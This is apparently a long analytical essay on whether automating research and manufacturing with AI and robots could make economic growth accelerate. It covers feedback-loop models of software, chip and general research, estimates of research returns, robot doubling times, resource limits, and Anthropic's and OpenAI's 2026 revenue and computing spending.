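The models of robot inventors described so far use one difficulty exponent, β, for all research. But β is about 3.1 for the US economy as a whole and only about 0.2 for computer chips, which software inventors run on. If these inventors can improve their own chips and code, the feedback loop could be much stronger than we would expect from the economy-wide figure. Davidson and colleagues therefore give each kind of research its own exponent and work out how the feedback loops combine.

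### Chips times software

In their model, robot inventors are AI systems, and the amount of work these systems can do is AI labour:

AI labour = chips × software

"Chips" means the total computing power available to run AI, and "software" means how much work an AI system gets out of each unit of that power. Doubling either doubles AI labour. Both have grown quickly. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues point out in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their paper, that the stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012.

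AI labour works in four sectors. Three of them do research, one on software, one on chips and one on everything else (general technology). The fourth produces goods and services. In each sector, AI does a fraction f of the tasks that people do today, and people do the rest.

### Loops with and without extra output

The software loop is the shortest. AI systems find ways to get more work out of each chip, which increases AI labour, and some of that labour goes back into software research. This can happen with a fixed stock of chips, without the economy producing anything more. If the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating by itself, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

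Chip research doesn't need growing output either, but it needs factories to keep making chips. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on chips. If AI systems design chips that deliver twice as much computing power per dollar, the same spending eventually buys twice as much AI labour.

The other two loops work by raising economic output. General research makes the whole economy more productive, and AI labour in production raises output directly. A richer economy can then spend more on chips.

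All four loops pass through AI labour, so each one strengthens the others. For example, better software provides more AI labour for chip design, and better chips provide more for software and general research.

### The condition for accelerating growth

Growth accelerates if a 1% rise in AI labour eventually leads to a further rise of more than 1%.

Take an economy where AI does 15% of the tasks in every sector, with a constant population. If AI labour rises by 1%, the effects are:

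- Research effort on software rises by 0.15%. Returns to software research are about 1, so software eventually improves by 0.15%.
- Research effort on chips also rises by 0.15%. Returns there are about 5, so chips improve by 0.75%.
- General technology improves by only about 0.05%, because returns are about 0.32. This raises output by 0.08% once the economy has invested in more ordinary machines, and spending on chips rises with output.
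- AI labour in production raises output by 0.09% directly, and by 0.15% once ordinary machines have kept pace.

The effects add up to 1.13%, so growth accelerates. In general, the condition is:

f(software) × r(software) + f(chips) × r(chips) + f(general) × r(general) ÷ (1 − α) + f(production) > 1

Here r is the returns to research in each sector and 1 − α is the labour share, about 0.6. With the values that Davidson and colleagues use, this becomes:

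1 × f(software) + 5 × f(chips) + 0.53 × f(general) + 1 × f(production) > 1

| Sector | Weight | Where the weight comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software research | about 1 | Measured returns for chess engines and computer vision |
| Chip research | 5 | Moore's Law: 1 ÷ 0.2 |
| General research | 0.53 | Economy-wide returns of 0.32, divided by the labour share of 0.6 |
| Production | 1 | The labour share divided by itself |

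Two of the weights involve dividing by the labour share because extra output also funds more ordinary machines, which raise output further. Human work has a weight of 0.6 in production, so if AI takes over a fraction f of that work, AI labour has a weight of 0.6 × f, which becomes f after dividing by the labour share of 0.6.

If software and chips never improved and machines did all general research, the condition would reduce to 0.53 + f(production) > 1, or f(production) > 0.47. This is essentially the 46% threshold for production in the simpler economy with one research sector.

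With software and chips included, the thresholds are much lower:

| Where AI takes over tasks | Share of tasks needed |
| --- | --- |
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
| Software and chip research only | 17% |
| Chip research only | 20% |
| Software research only | about 100% |

The 13% is so low mainly because of chips, which contribute about two thirds of the total at that point. In their column, Davidson and colleagues write that automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in production. By the weights above, the effect is five times that of automating a task in production, and almost ten times that of automating one in general research.

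Automation can also greatly speed up growth before it reaches the threshold. If the weighted sum is 0.5, each round of the loop is half the size of the one before, and an initial increase of 1% grows to 2% (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …). If the sum is 0.9, the same increase grows to 10%. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

### How soon growth would explode

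A company that concentrated on AI research might automate software research long before AI could do much else. Suppose AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other three sectors:

1 × 1 + 5 × 0.05 + 0.53 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.05 = 1.33

The software loop alone is right at the threshold, and a little automation elsewhere takes the economy well past it. Davidson and colleagues simulate this case and two others with a model calibrated to recent trends in AI.

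| Automation | Weighted sum | Years until output becomes infinite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | 16 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | 9 |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | 6 |

(The body of the paper gives the first two dates the other way round. The order here follows the figure caption, and it is the one that makes sense, since more automation should bring the date forward.)

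Output becomes infinite soonest in the last case, even though its sum is lower than 1.51. The sum determines whether growth accelerates, but the date also depends on how fast the loop is moving at the start. Software already improves very quickly, which is probably why fully automating software research has such a rapid effect. If the sum is just above one, output may take many decades to become infinite.

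These dates depend on strong assumptions. The simulation implies investment rates of 41% and 25% of output, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu call a saving rate of about 20% normal for a Western country. It also starts with the automation already in place, so the six years don't include the time needed to build AI that can do all software research.

The most important assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so that plentiful AI labour can always make up for scarce human labour. Jones and Tonetti's data are hard to reconcile with this. At an elasticity of one, the share of income that goes to machines should equal the share of tasks they do. By their estimates, machines did 81% of the tasks in US private business in 2023, but only 42% of its income went to machines. The 81% figure comes from ChatGPT and may be quite inaccurate, but it would have to be about twice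 the true share for the data to match the assumption.

If the elasticity is lower, the remaining human tasks become a bottleneck and the weights shrink over time, unless AI takes over those tasks quickly enough. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important and say their result shows what is possible.

### Returns to software research

The six-year case depends on a software weight of about 1, which is also the value at which a software loop would just sustain itself, so small errors in this number matter a lot.

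Most estimates come from fields where researchers can measure how much less computing power a program needs over time to get the same result. Researchers then compare this improvement with the growth in research effort. Erdil and colleagues estimate about 0.8 for computer chess. Epoch AI's estimates for other software include 1.1 for linear programming, a standard optimisation method, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems.

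*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) adds an estimate for language models. It measures research effort by the number of papers published in a field.

| Field | Returns to research | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

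Language models are the most relevant of the three to AI that does research, and their whole range is above one. At a value of 1.89, AI would need to do only 53% of software research for the software loop to accelerate on its own.

But counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. Ho and Whitfill point out that the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses "residual connections" inspired by work in computer vision, which a count of language papers would miss. They also have only an average rate of software progress, so they must assume the rate was constant. When they use OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power instead of papers, they estimate returns of a little under one.

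*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, takes the evidence to mean that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more cautious about Erdil and colleagues' estimates. It calls the evidence inconclusive, but considers accelerating growth in software plausible and recommends preparing for it. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach a high, roughly human level of intelligence.

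### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run AI systems. Over the periods these studies cover, computing power for experiments grew while software improved, but it wouldn't grow in a software loop running on a fixed stock of chips.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the research input at AI companies, judging by its share of research spending. If researchers and computing power substitute for each other with an elasticity of one, then 1% more AI researchers on the same chips would raise research effort by only a third of a percent. That would divide all the estimates of returns by three. The figure for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, which is too low for the software loop to sustain itself.

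The adjustment is less severe when chips are also improving, because new chips speed up experiments. If AI does all software research and 5% of other tasks, the weighted sum falls from 1.33 to about 0.88 with a software weight of 1, so growth would slow down. With the higher estimate for language models, the sum would be about 1.4 and growth would still accelerate.

If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor is below one, adding AI researchers without more computing power would soon contribute almost nothing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates this elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The estimates range from almost no substitution to easy substitution, depending on how the model represents research, so they don't settle how strictly computing power would limit progress.

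Ho and Whitfill would like to see experiments instead. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they discover. It could also test how often ideas that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a lack of chips would matter less. Such tests may be expensive, though, because the final check on an idea is a full-size training run.

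### More AI researchers or better ones

By treating AI labour as a single quantity, the standard model also implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

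Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power delivers on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. With a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of people, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these ratios are above one:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

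capability returns = yearly fall in the human share of tasks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

If only AI efficiency improves, the pace of research is eventually limited by how quickly people finish their tasks, while if only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

In the main calibration, efficiency grows by 92% a year and research effort by 86%, both continuously compounded, so efficiency returns are 1.07, very close to the weight of about 1 that Davidson and colleagues use.

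Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of all AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Given how work is divided between short and long tasks in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. Software improvements account for a little under half of the horizon's growth, and more computing power accounts for the rest. With σ at 0.61, capability returns are 3.45.

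Both conditions therefore hold in the main calibration, but the efficiency condition only just does. Tadepalli then draws the inputs at random 200,000 times from the ranges that published estimates support. Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of them.

Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The result depends largely on the growth rate of efficiency, and estimates of that rate differ by a factor of more than ten. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tracked the price of running openly available models at a fixed level of performance on science questions. They found that efficiency rose 3.2-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. In other work, they retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, and found that the innovations that helped equally at any scale raised efficiency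 by only about 9% a year.

Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, which makes it optimistic. On the other hand, it assumes AI never takes over the last research task. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task, which may understate how much such an AI could do.

### Returns to chip research

The low thresholds depend on the weight of 5 for chips, which may be too high for AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, also start from returns of about 5, but note that this figure includes every input to chip research. If thinking accounts for 60% of those inputs and equipment and materials for the rest, the returns to thinking alone are about 3.

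They then double this to 6, because more computing power can be used to train more capable AI as well as to run more of it. Finally, they lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and suggest going lower still because experts think current chip technology is approaching physical limits. The doubling is the least certain of these steps, but they think the returns are well above one.

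The next table shows how the 2026 model's results change with different weights for software and chip research. The last column is the weighted sum when AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere.

| Software weight | Chip weight | Threshold, all sectors | Threshold, software and chips | Sum with full software automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 13% | 17% | 1.33 |
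| 1 | 3 | 18% | 25% | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 28% | 50% | 1.13 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 14% | 17% | 1.16 |
| 1.89 | 5 | 12% | 15% | 2.22 |

The thresholds for equal automation hardly change with the software weight, but they double if chip research becomes as hard as software research. With full software automation, the thresholds depend much more on the software weight than on the difficulty of chip research. Doubts about whether Moore's Law will continue therefore weaken the 13% figure more than the six-year simulation, which is more vulnerable to a shortage of computing power for experiments.

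### Subjective odds for each loop

Before the 2026 model appeared, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill roughly estimated how likely AI progress was to accelerate once AI did all the relevant work. Their third feedback loop, chip production, includes robots that build chip factories. They expect this loop to be the strongest because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in robot technology would add to that growth.

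| Loops in operation | Chance that progress accelerates |
| --- | --- |
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

They call their note rough and say they aren't very confident in its methods. Their odds leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower than those odds.

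Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the combined odds at 75%. If the loops were independent, there would be an 82.5% chance that either software or chip technology was strong enough by itself, and adding their strengths together could only raise the odds. The estimate is lower because the same disappointment could weaken several loops at once. For example, if extra intelligence turns out to be little help in research, every loop will be weaker than they expect.

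## The time and materials needed to build more robots

Building another robot takes a factory, metal, electricity and time, whereas software can be copied in moments. If robots can do all the work of building robots, including building the factories and power stations, their number can grow without any more people. How much this accelerates economic growth depends on how long each round of building takes and how soon the robots run short of something they can't make.

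Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, divides the process into three stages.

### From directed workers to self-building factories

In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI systems direct them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that software can follow what they do and advise them on the spot. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. It attributes a factor of two to ordinary workers getting closer to the best ones, a factor of three to firms being better run, and a factor of two to office workers moving to manual jobs once AI had taken over their old ones. These factors probably overlap, since better workers must be part of the reason top firms outperform average ones. The gain is one-off because the extra output still can't be used to make more workers.

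In the second stage, robots replace the workers. The system that copies itself will probably be a network of factories rather than a single robot. The factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the whole network can build a second network. Many of the early robots may have a human shape because existing equipment suits human bodies. The third stage, nanotechnology, is by far the most speculative. It relies on small things being quicker to build than large ones, as bacteria multiply faster than animals.

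Forethought expects a feedback loop of robots building more robots to begin later than one in software. AI research covers a fairly narrow range of tasks, which take place entirely on computers and leave plenty of records to train on. Physical work is more varied, and collecting data on it is expensive.

It also expects the physical loop to be slower, for two reasons. One is that robot technology improves more slowly. AI software doubles in efficiency every year or less and chips deliver twice as much computing per dollar about every two years, while the guess for robots is a doubling every one to four years. This isn't a strong argument, because that range includes the figure for chips. The more convincing reason is that a company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to manufacture millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

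### How fast a stock of robots could double

Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and unlimited AI to control the machines.

The preferred method estimates how quickly factories could reproduce themselves. In 2022, US manufacturers added about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital they used. If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the capital stock would double in about two years. This leaves out labour costs, but running factories day and night should more than make up for them. Very capable AI management might also cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, bringing it to roughly a year or less.

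Doubling the number of factories would also require doubling the mines, ports and power stations they depend on. Erdil and Besiroglu use a US capital stock of $70 trillion and an annual output of about $20 trillion. At that rate, the economy would take 3.5 years to reproduce its capital even if nobody consumed anything, though the $70 trillion includes housing, which robots wouldn't need.

The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot with the same skills would do three times as much work by running around the clock, and good direction might double that. In that case, its work would be worth $240,000 a year, and if it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months.

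That price assumes the factory already exists. Manufacturers might normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years. If the number of robots has to double in one year, they must recover the cost in that year, which makes this part of the price ten times as high. Building the factory in weeks instead of a year or two would also be very expensive, if it were possible. Forethought judges that these problems would be mild if doubling took about two years, then shortens its estimate to about one year because AI would replace the people who now do the design and planning.

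The agreement between the two methods isn't very reassuring, because the adjustments are about as large as the results. The note's conclusions range from about a year in the main text to "a few years" in the appendix. It also mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years. But those industries could draw labour and materials from a much larger economy, which robots couldn't do once they made up most of the economy.

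Robots would multiply faster as each one took less time and material to build. If those requirements halved, the same output would be enough to build twice as many robots, and the growth rate would double. There is no trustworthy estimate of how much production experience it takes to halve them for robots, so Forethought looks at other industries.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
| --- | --- |
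| Moore's Law | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |

The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which didn't provide its raw data. The figures for Moore's Law, agriculture and the whole economy come from Bloom and colleagues, who measured research effort rather than production. Their figures apply here only if research effort doubles whenever the number of robots does.

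Forethought estimates that the time it takes the number of robots to double halves after every one to five doublings. If it halves after every three, and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. After five and a quarter years there are 512 times as many robots, and the next doubling takes six and a half weeks. If the pattern continued forever, the number of robots would become infinite after six years. If the doubling time halved after every five doublings instead, this would take ten years.

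Some limit would eventually stop the pattern, and Forethought uses animals to estimate it roughly. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought treats days or weeks as the shortest time in which the number of robots could double. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can multiply that quickly, but not that anything able to build a steel mill can.

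### The robots that exist today

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The number had more than doubled in seven years. At 9% growth a year, it would take eight years to double again.

Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, and 59% of them were in China. The number in use rose by only about 420,000, so roughly three in ten of the new robots replaced old ones. The International Federation of Robotics expects annual installations to grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year, which would not be explosive growth.

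Humanoid robots are still rare. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga* reports that the federation counted them for the first time and found that about 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Many buyers wanted them to generate training data for AI, not to do a job, and carmakers that are testing them typically have fewer than ten. Bank of America forecasts deliveries of 90,000 in 2026, but the increase would reflect demand from people and firms, and these robots aren't yet building more robots.

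### Generation time

The models in earlier sections use continuous equations, in which every improvement immediately speeds up the next. In reality, somebody has to design a better machine, build it and put it to work before it can contribute. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines how this delay affects a feedback loop. He writes about AI systems that improve AI, but the same mathematics applies to robots that build robots.

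Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one trip round the loop takes. If every trip takes a year, a loop can complete only 50 trips in 50 years. Fifty finite gains add up to a finite total, however large each one is, so there can't be a singularity. The same is true if trips get shorter but never take less than a day, or less than a second.

A singularity therefore requires infinitely many trips in a finite time. Ord proves that it occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

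- the generation times of all the trips add up to a finite total
- the gains from all the trips add up to an infinite total

Trips that take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/4 of a year and so on meet the first condition, because they add up to two years. If the trips take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the condition fails, because their total eventually passes any number. The total grows so slowly, though, that the loop would complete more than 12,000 trips in the first ten years. Generation time therefore has to approach zero fast enough for the total to stay finite.

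Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing to meet the other. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies the loop's capability, A, by 2^A. In the second, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The first loop grows far faster at the start but never reaches a singularity, whereas the second does.

Doubling time is easier to measure than generation time, but it doesn't settle whether the number of factories would become infinite by some date. Even if a robot factory always took six months to build, improving technology could let the existing factories double their number in the first six months, quadruple it in the next six and multiply it by eight in the six after that. The doubling time would fall from six months to three, then two, and keep falling towards zero. The generation time would stay at six months, so the number of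 factories would be finite at every date.

### Between exponential and singular growth

In the factory example, growth is faster than exponential but does not lead to a singularity. Economists' usual formula cannot describe such growth, because any growth rate that rises as a power of size leads to a singularity.

Ord gives an alternative in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of size. Each doubling then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. Size grows as a double exponential, so its number of digits grows exponentially. For example, a quantity might go from 10 to 100, 10,000, 100 million and then 10^16 in equal periods. In continuous models, only a narrow range of formulas produces this kind of growth. But if each cycle of growth takes some minimum time, it occurs whenever larger systems make proportionally larger gains.

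Ord's argument against a singularity also applies if factories turn out robots one after another rather than in separate generations. In a continuous version of the model, today's progress depends on the level of technology a fixed time ago, and that delay rules out a singularity too.

He thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Some improvements to AI take seconds, but others take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth will start out exponential at human speed, accelerate as machines shorten generation times, settle into a much faster exponential when those times can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

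Measuring a loop's strength today can't settle whether growth will end in a singularity, because that depends on what happens at every later level of technology.

### Clancy's robots with a speed limit

In Clancy's unconstrained example, each step needs twice as many inventor-years but lets the economy afford ten times as many robots. The next table compares this with a case in which the number of robots can at most double each year, even if the economy can afford more. Both cases again start with a step that takes 100 years.

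| Step | Years with no speed limit | Years if robots can at most double each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 0.006 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 1.0 |

At first the limit hardly matters, because even a tenfold increase in robots takes only a little over three years, and the step takes much longer than that. From step 4 onwards, the economy can afford far more robots than it has had time to build. The work then doubles with every step and the number of robots doubles every year, so each step takes about a year.

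Growth is steady, as in Clancy's human economy, but energy use rises tenfold every year instead of every century. A human population that doubled every year would increase its energy use just as fast. If robots could double every six weeks, each tenfold rise would eventually take six weeks.

The limit in this example is stricter than a minimum generation time because it also restricts how much each trip can add. Better technology might loosen the limit, and the steps would then keep shrinking until robots were multiplying as fast as possible.

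Delays also slow economies whose growth doesn't accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy with no technological progress in which investment takes effect gradually. By their formula, an economy that would grow by 30% a year without delays grows by 24% if the average delay is one year, 19% if it is a little over three years, and 13% if it is ten. A delay of a little over three years therefore cuts growth by nearly 40% and takes it well below the 30% a year that they define as explosive, so their view that delays of a few years hardly matter seems too relaxed.

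### Land, energy and minerals

Robots can build mines and solar panels, but they can't make more land, ore or sunlight. Fixed inputs like these weaken the feedback loop the way human workers did in the three-equation economy.

Suppose that robots do all the work, and that 1% more of the fixed inputs would raise output by s%. Doubling all the other inputs would then less than double output. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, growth accelerates only if the inputs that can be accumulated have a combined weight above 0.68, which means s must be below 0.32. Kremer's generous estimate for land in farming societies, one third, would narrowly prevent acceleration, while his alternative of one tenth is well below that limit. With the higher returns to research that Ekerdt and Wu's estimates imply, growth could accelerate with s as high as about 0.6.

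A fixed input becomes more important as it grows scarce unless other inputs can replace it, as with the remaining human tasks in research. A robot can't run on less and less electricity forever, so it matters how far the economy can expand before an accelerating loop runs into such a shortage.

Erdil and Besiroglu find that energy and land leave a good deal of room for growth. They calculate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. People have built on about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for an increase approaching a hundredfold. A hundredfold rise in output takes less than 18 years at 30% growth a year, and less than seven at one doubling a year. So if resource use rose in proportion to output, these limits would permit explosive growth but would end it within a couple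 of decades.

Forethought is much more optimistic. It calculates that 5% of the Earth's sunlight could power 10^14 humanoid robots if each used as much energy as a human body. Manufacturers have built fewer than 100,000 humanoids, so the number of robots could rise a billionfold. If their cost halved with every three doublings in number, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few hours before energy ran short.

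Forethought's calculation starts from the wrong number. The loop includes factories, machines and infrastructure, and the world economy already uses energy equal to about 0.01% of incoming sunlight, by one of Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates. Going from 0.01% to 5% is only a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings. On the same learning curve, the doubling time would fall to about six and a half weeks, unless machines also came to use much less energy. Forethought acknowledges that its calculation leaves out other physical capital, and that a type of machine whose cost fell more slowly could hold back the rest.

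Both analyses cover minerals in less detail. Forethought expects energy to run short before raw materials do, but it doesn't estimate how quickly mining could expand. The rate of that expansion may affect the speed of the loop more than the amount of ore that exists.

Beyond the Earth, the speed of light sets a limit that invention probably can't remove. Clancy puts the time needed to spread across the galaxy at around a million years, instead of the three months in his unconstrained example. The Milky Way's disc is about 100,000 light-years across, so the minimum is probably nearer 100,000 years. As Ord notes, even if a civilisation expands at the speed of light, the volume it can reach grows only with the cube of time. After a century, that volume is growing by about 3% a year, and after a thousand years by 0.3%.

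### Whether limits prevent acceleration or only end it

If technology has a highest possible level, growth in Clancy's model follows the same path until the economy reaches it, and progress then stops. But that level may be low. Ord lists several reasons why AI progress could stall long before it reached the limits of physics, such as a lack of training data or the shortcomings of neural networks. An input already in short supply could keep growth from ever accelerating.

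Erdil and Besiroglu think it very unlikely (1% to 10%) that fundamental physical limits would block explosive growth once AI had automated most work, and unlikely (10% to 33%) that bottlenecks such as land, energy and slow investment would. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the age of farming, and one major bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped responding to output. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up by a further factor of ten, though one past case is a weak basis for any such rule. They lower the figure because labour and capital together seem to have a weight well above 0.68, and because China has sustained growth of around 10% a year, with a peak of about 15%. But China was partly catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere, which a world of robot inventors couldn't do.

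Given all the objections, including regulation, they consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do most or all of the work people do. They call probabilities below 20% unreasonably low.

Sceptics can accept that the economy has plenty of room to grow and still doubt that it can grow quickly. Machines have taken over more of the economy's work for decades, yet growth in rich countries has slowed. Many of the current limits on growth, such as construction times and energy supply, already constrain machines as well as people. If robots keep taking over tasks gradually, their number might keep growing at roughly today's rate. Even at 12% a year, there would be almost ten times as many robots in 20 years, without any explosion in growth.

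One reply is that today's industrial robots are a poor guide to general-purpose ones. A forecast of personal computer sales based on their growth before 1975 would have been badly wrong, because personal computers weren't yet better than the alternatives. Training a skilled worker takes about 20 years, whereas a factory might produce a skilled robot in days. These are good reasons to expect the number of robots to grow faster than 9% a year once they can do most physical work, but they don't show that the growth rate would keep rising. That depends on how quickly the slowest part of the loop, perhaps opening a mine or building a power line, can get faster.

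## AI companies that spend revenue on automated research

AI companies are the closest thing so far to an economy of robot inventors. Copying an AI system takes moments, but running the copies requires chips, which the companies buy partly with revenue from their systems. Some of those chips run AI systems that help develop better models, which then bring in more revenue. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that "closing the loop" in this way is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

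### What customers pay

Anthropic published its accounts in October and November 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from unnamed people who described a November call with investors. The table takes Anthropic's results from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and OpenAI's from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

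| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Rise from the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Latest revenue, scaled up to a full year | $81 billion (October) | about $50 billion (November) |
| Where the figures come from | stock-market filing | mostly unnamed people |

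The columns aren't fully comparable because the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. OpenAI's loss also seems to be an adjusted figure, which would leave out some costs. Anthropic made a profit of 15% of revenue in the same quarter by its own adjusted measure, which excludes share-based pay.

Figures from unnamed sources can also change a lot. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annual figure fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of a different accounting treatment.

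Growth has slowed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140% in the second quarter, three times its growth rate in the third. OpenAI's annualised revenue didn't rise in October and November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections.

Their models may still have improved. OpenAI has been cutting prices aggressively, and Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September, costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. When competition leads a company to pass the benefit of a better model on to customers, the company keeps less of it as money to spend on chips.

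### Who pays for the computing power

Anthropic's revenue now covers nearly all of its operating expenses. From January to September 2026 it took in $33.2 billion and had operating expenses of $34.5 billion, including $18.8 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Its net loss for the same months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that is an accounting charge, which arose because notes that investors can exchange for shares became more valuable as Anthropic did.

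Anthropic spent 201% of its revenue on computing alone in the first half of 2025 and 55% in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. OpenAI still depends much more on investors than Anthropic does. If it lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, its costs were about $21 billion, and customers paid slightly less than half of that.

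Investors' money matters more for what Anthropic plans to buy next. The company has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, and about half of that is due before the end of 2030. Its November share sale and a separate sale to seven technology companies raised about $105 billion after fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). It had already raised $141 billion since its founding, and it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

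Some of these investors are also Anthropic's suppliers. Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion of its shares, and both sell it computing power, so part of their money is likely to come back to them. Arrangements like this let a company buy chips before its customers have paid for them. They also make the loop depend on the stock market, because chip makers could find it harder to fund their customers if their own shares fell.

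### What the chips are used for

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates, in billions of dollars, how Anthropic divided its computing between customers and research.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 14-fold |
| All computing and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8-fold |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 2.3-fold |
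| Training, research and internal use (estimate) | 1.20 | 5.93 | 4.9-fold |

About two thirds of Anthropic's computing went to research and training, broadly defined. Anthropic doesn't publish this number, so Tom's Hardware estimated it by subtracting the cost of serving paying customers, and the most that free access to Claude could have cost, from the total.

Revenue grew much faster than spending on research computing, which rose only about 0.6% for each 1% rise in revenue. In the third quarter, however, total computing spending grew faster than revenue. By subtraction, Anthropic's total computing bill rose roughly 75%, from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose 47%.

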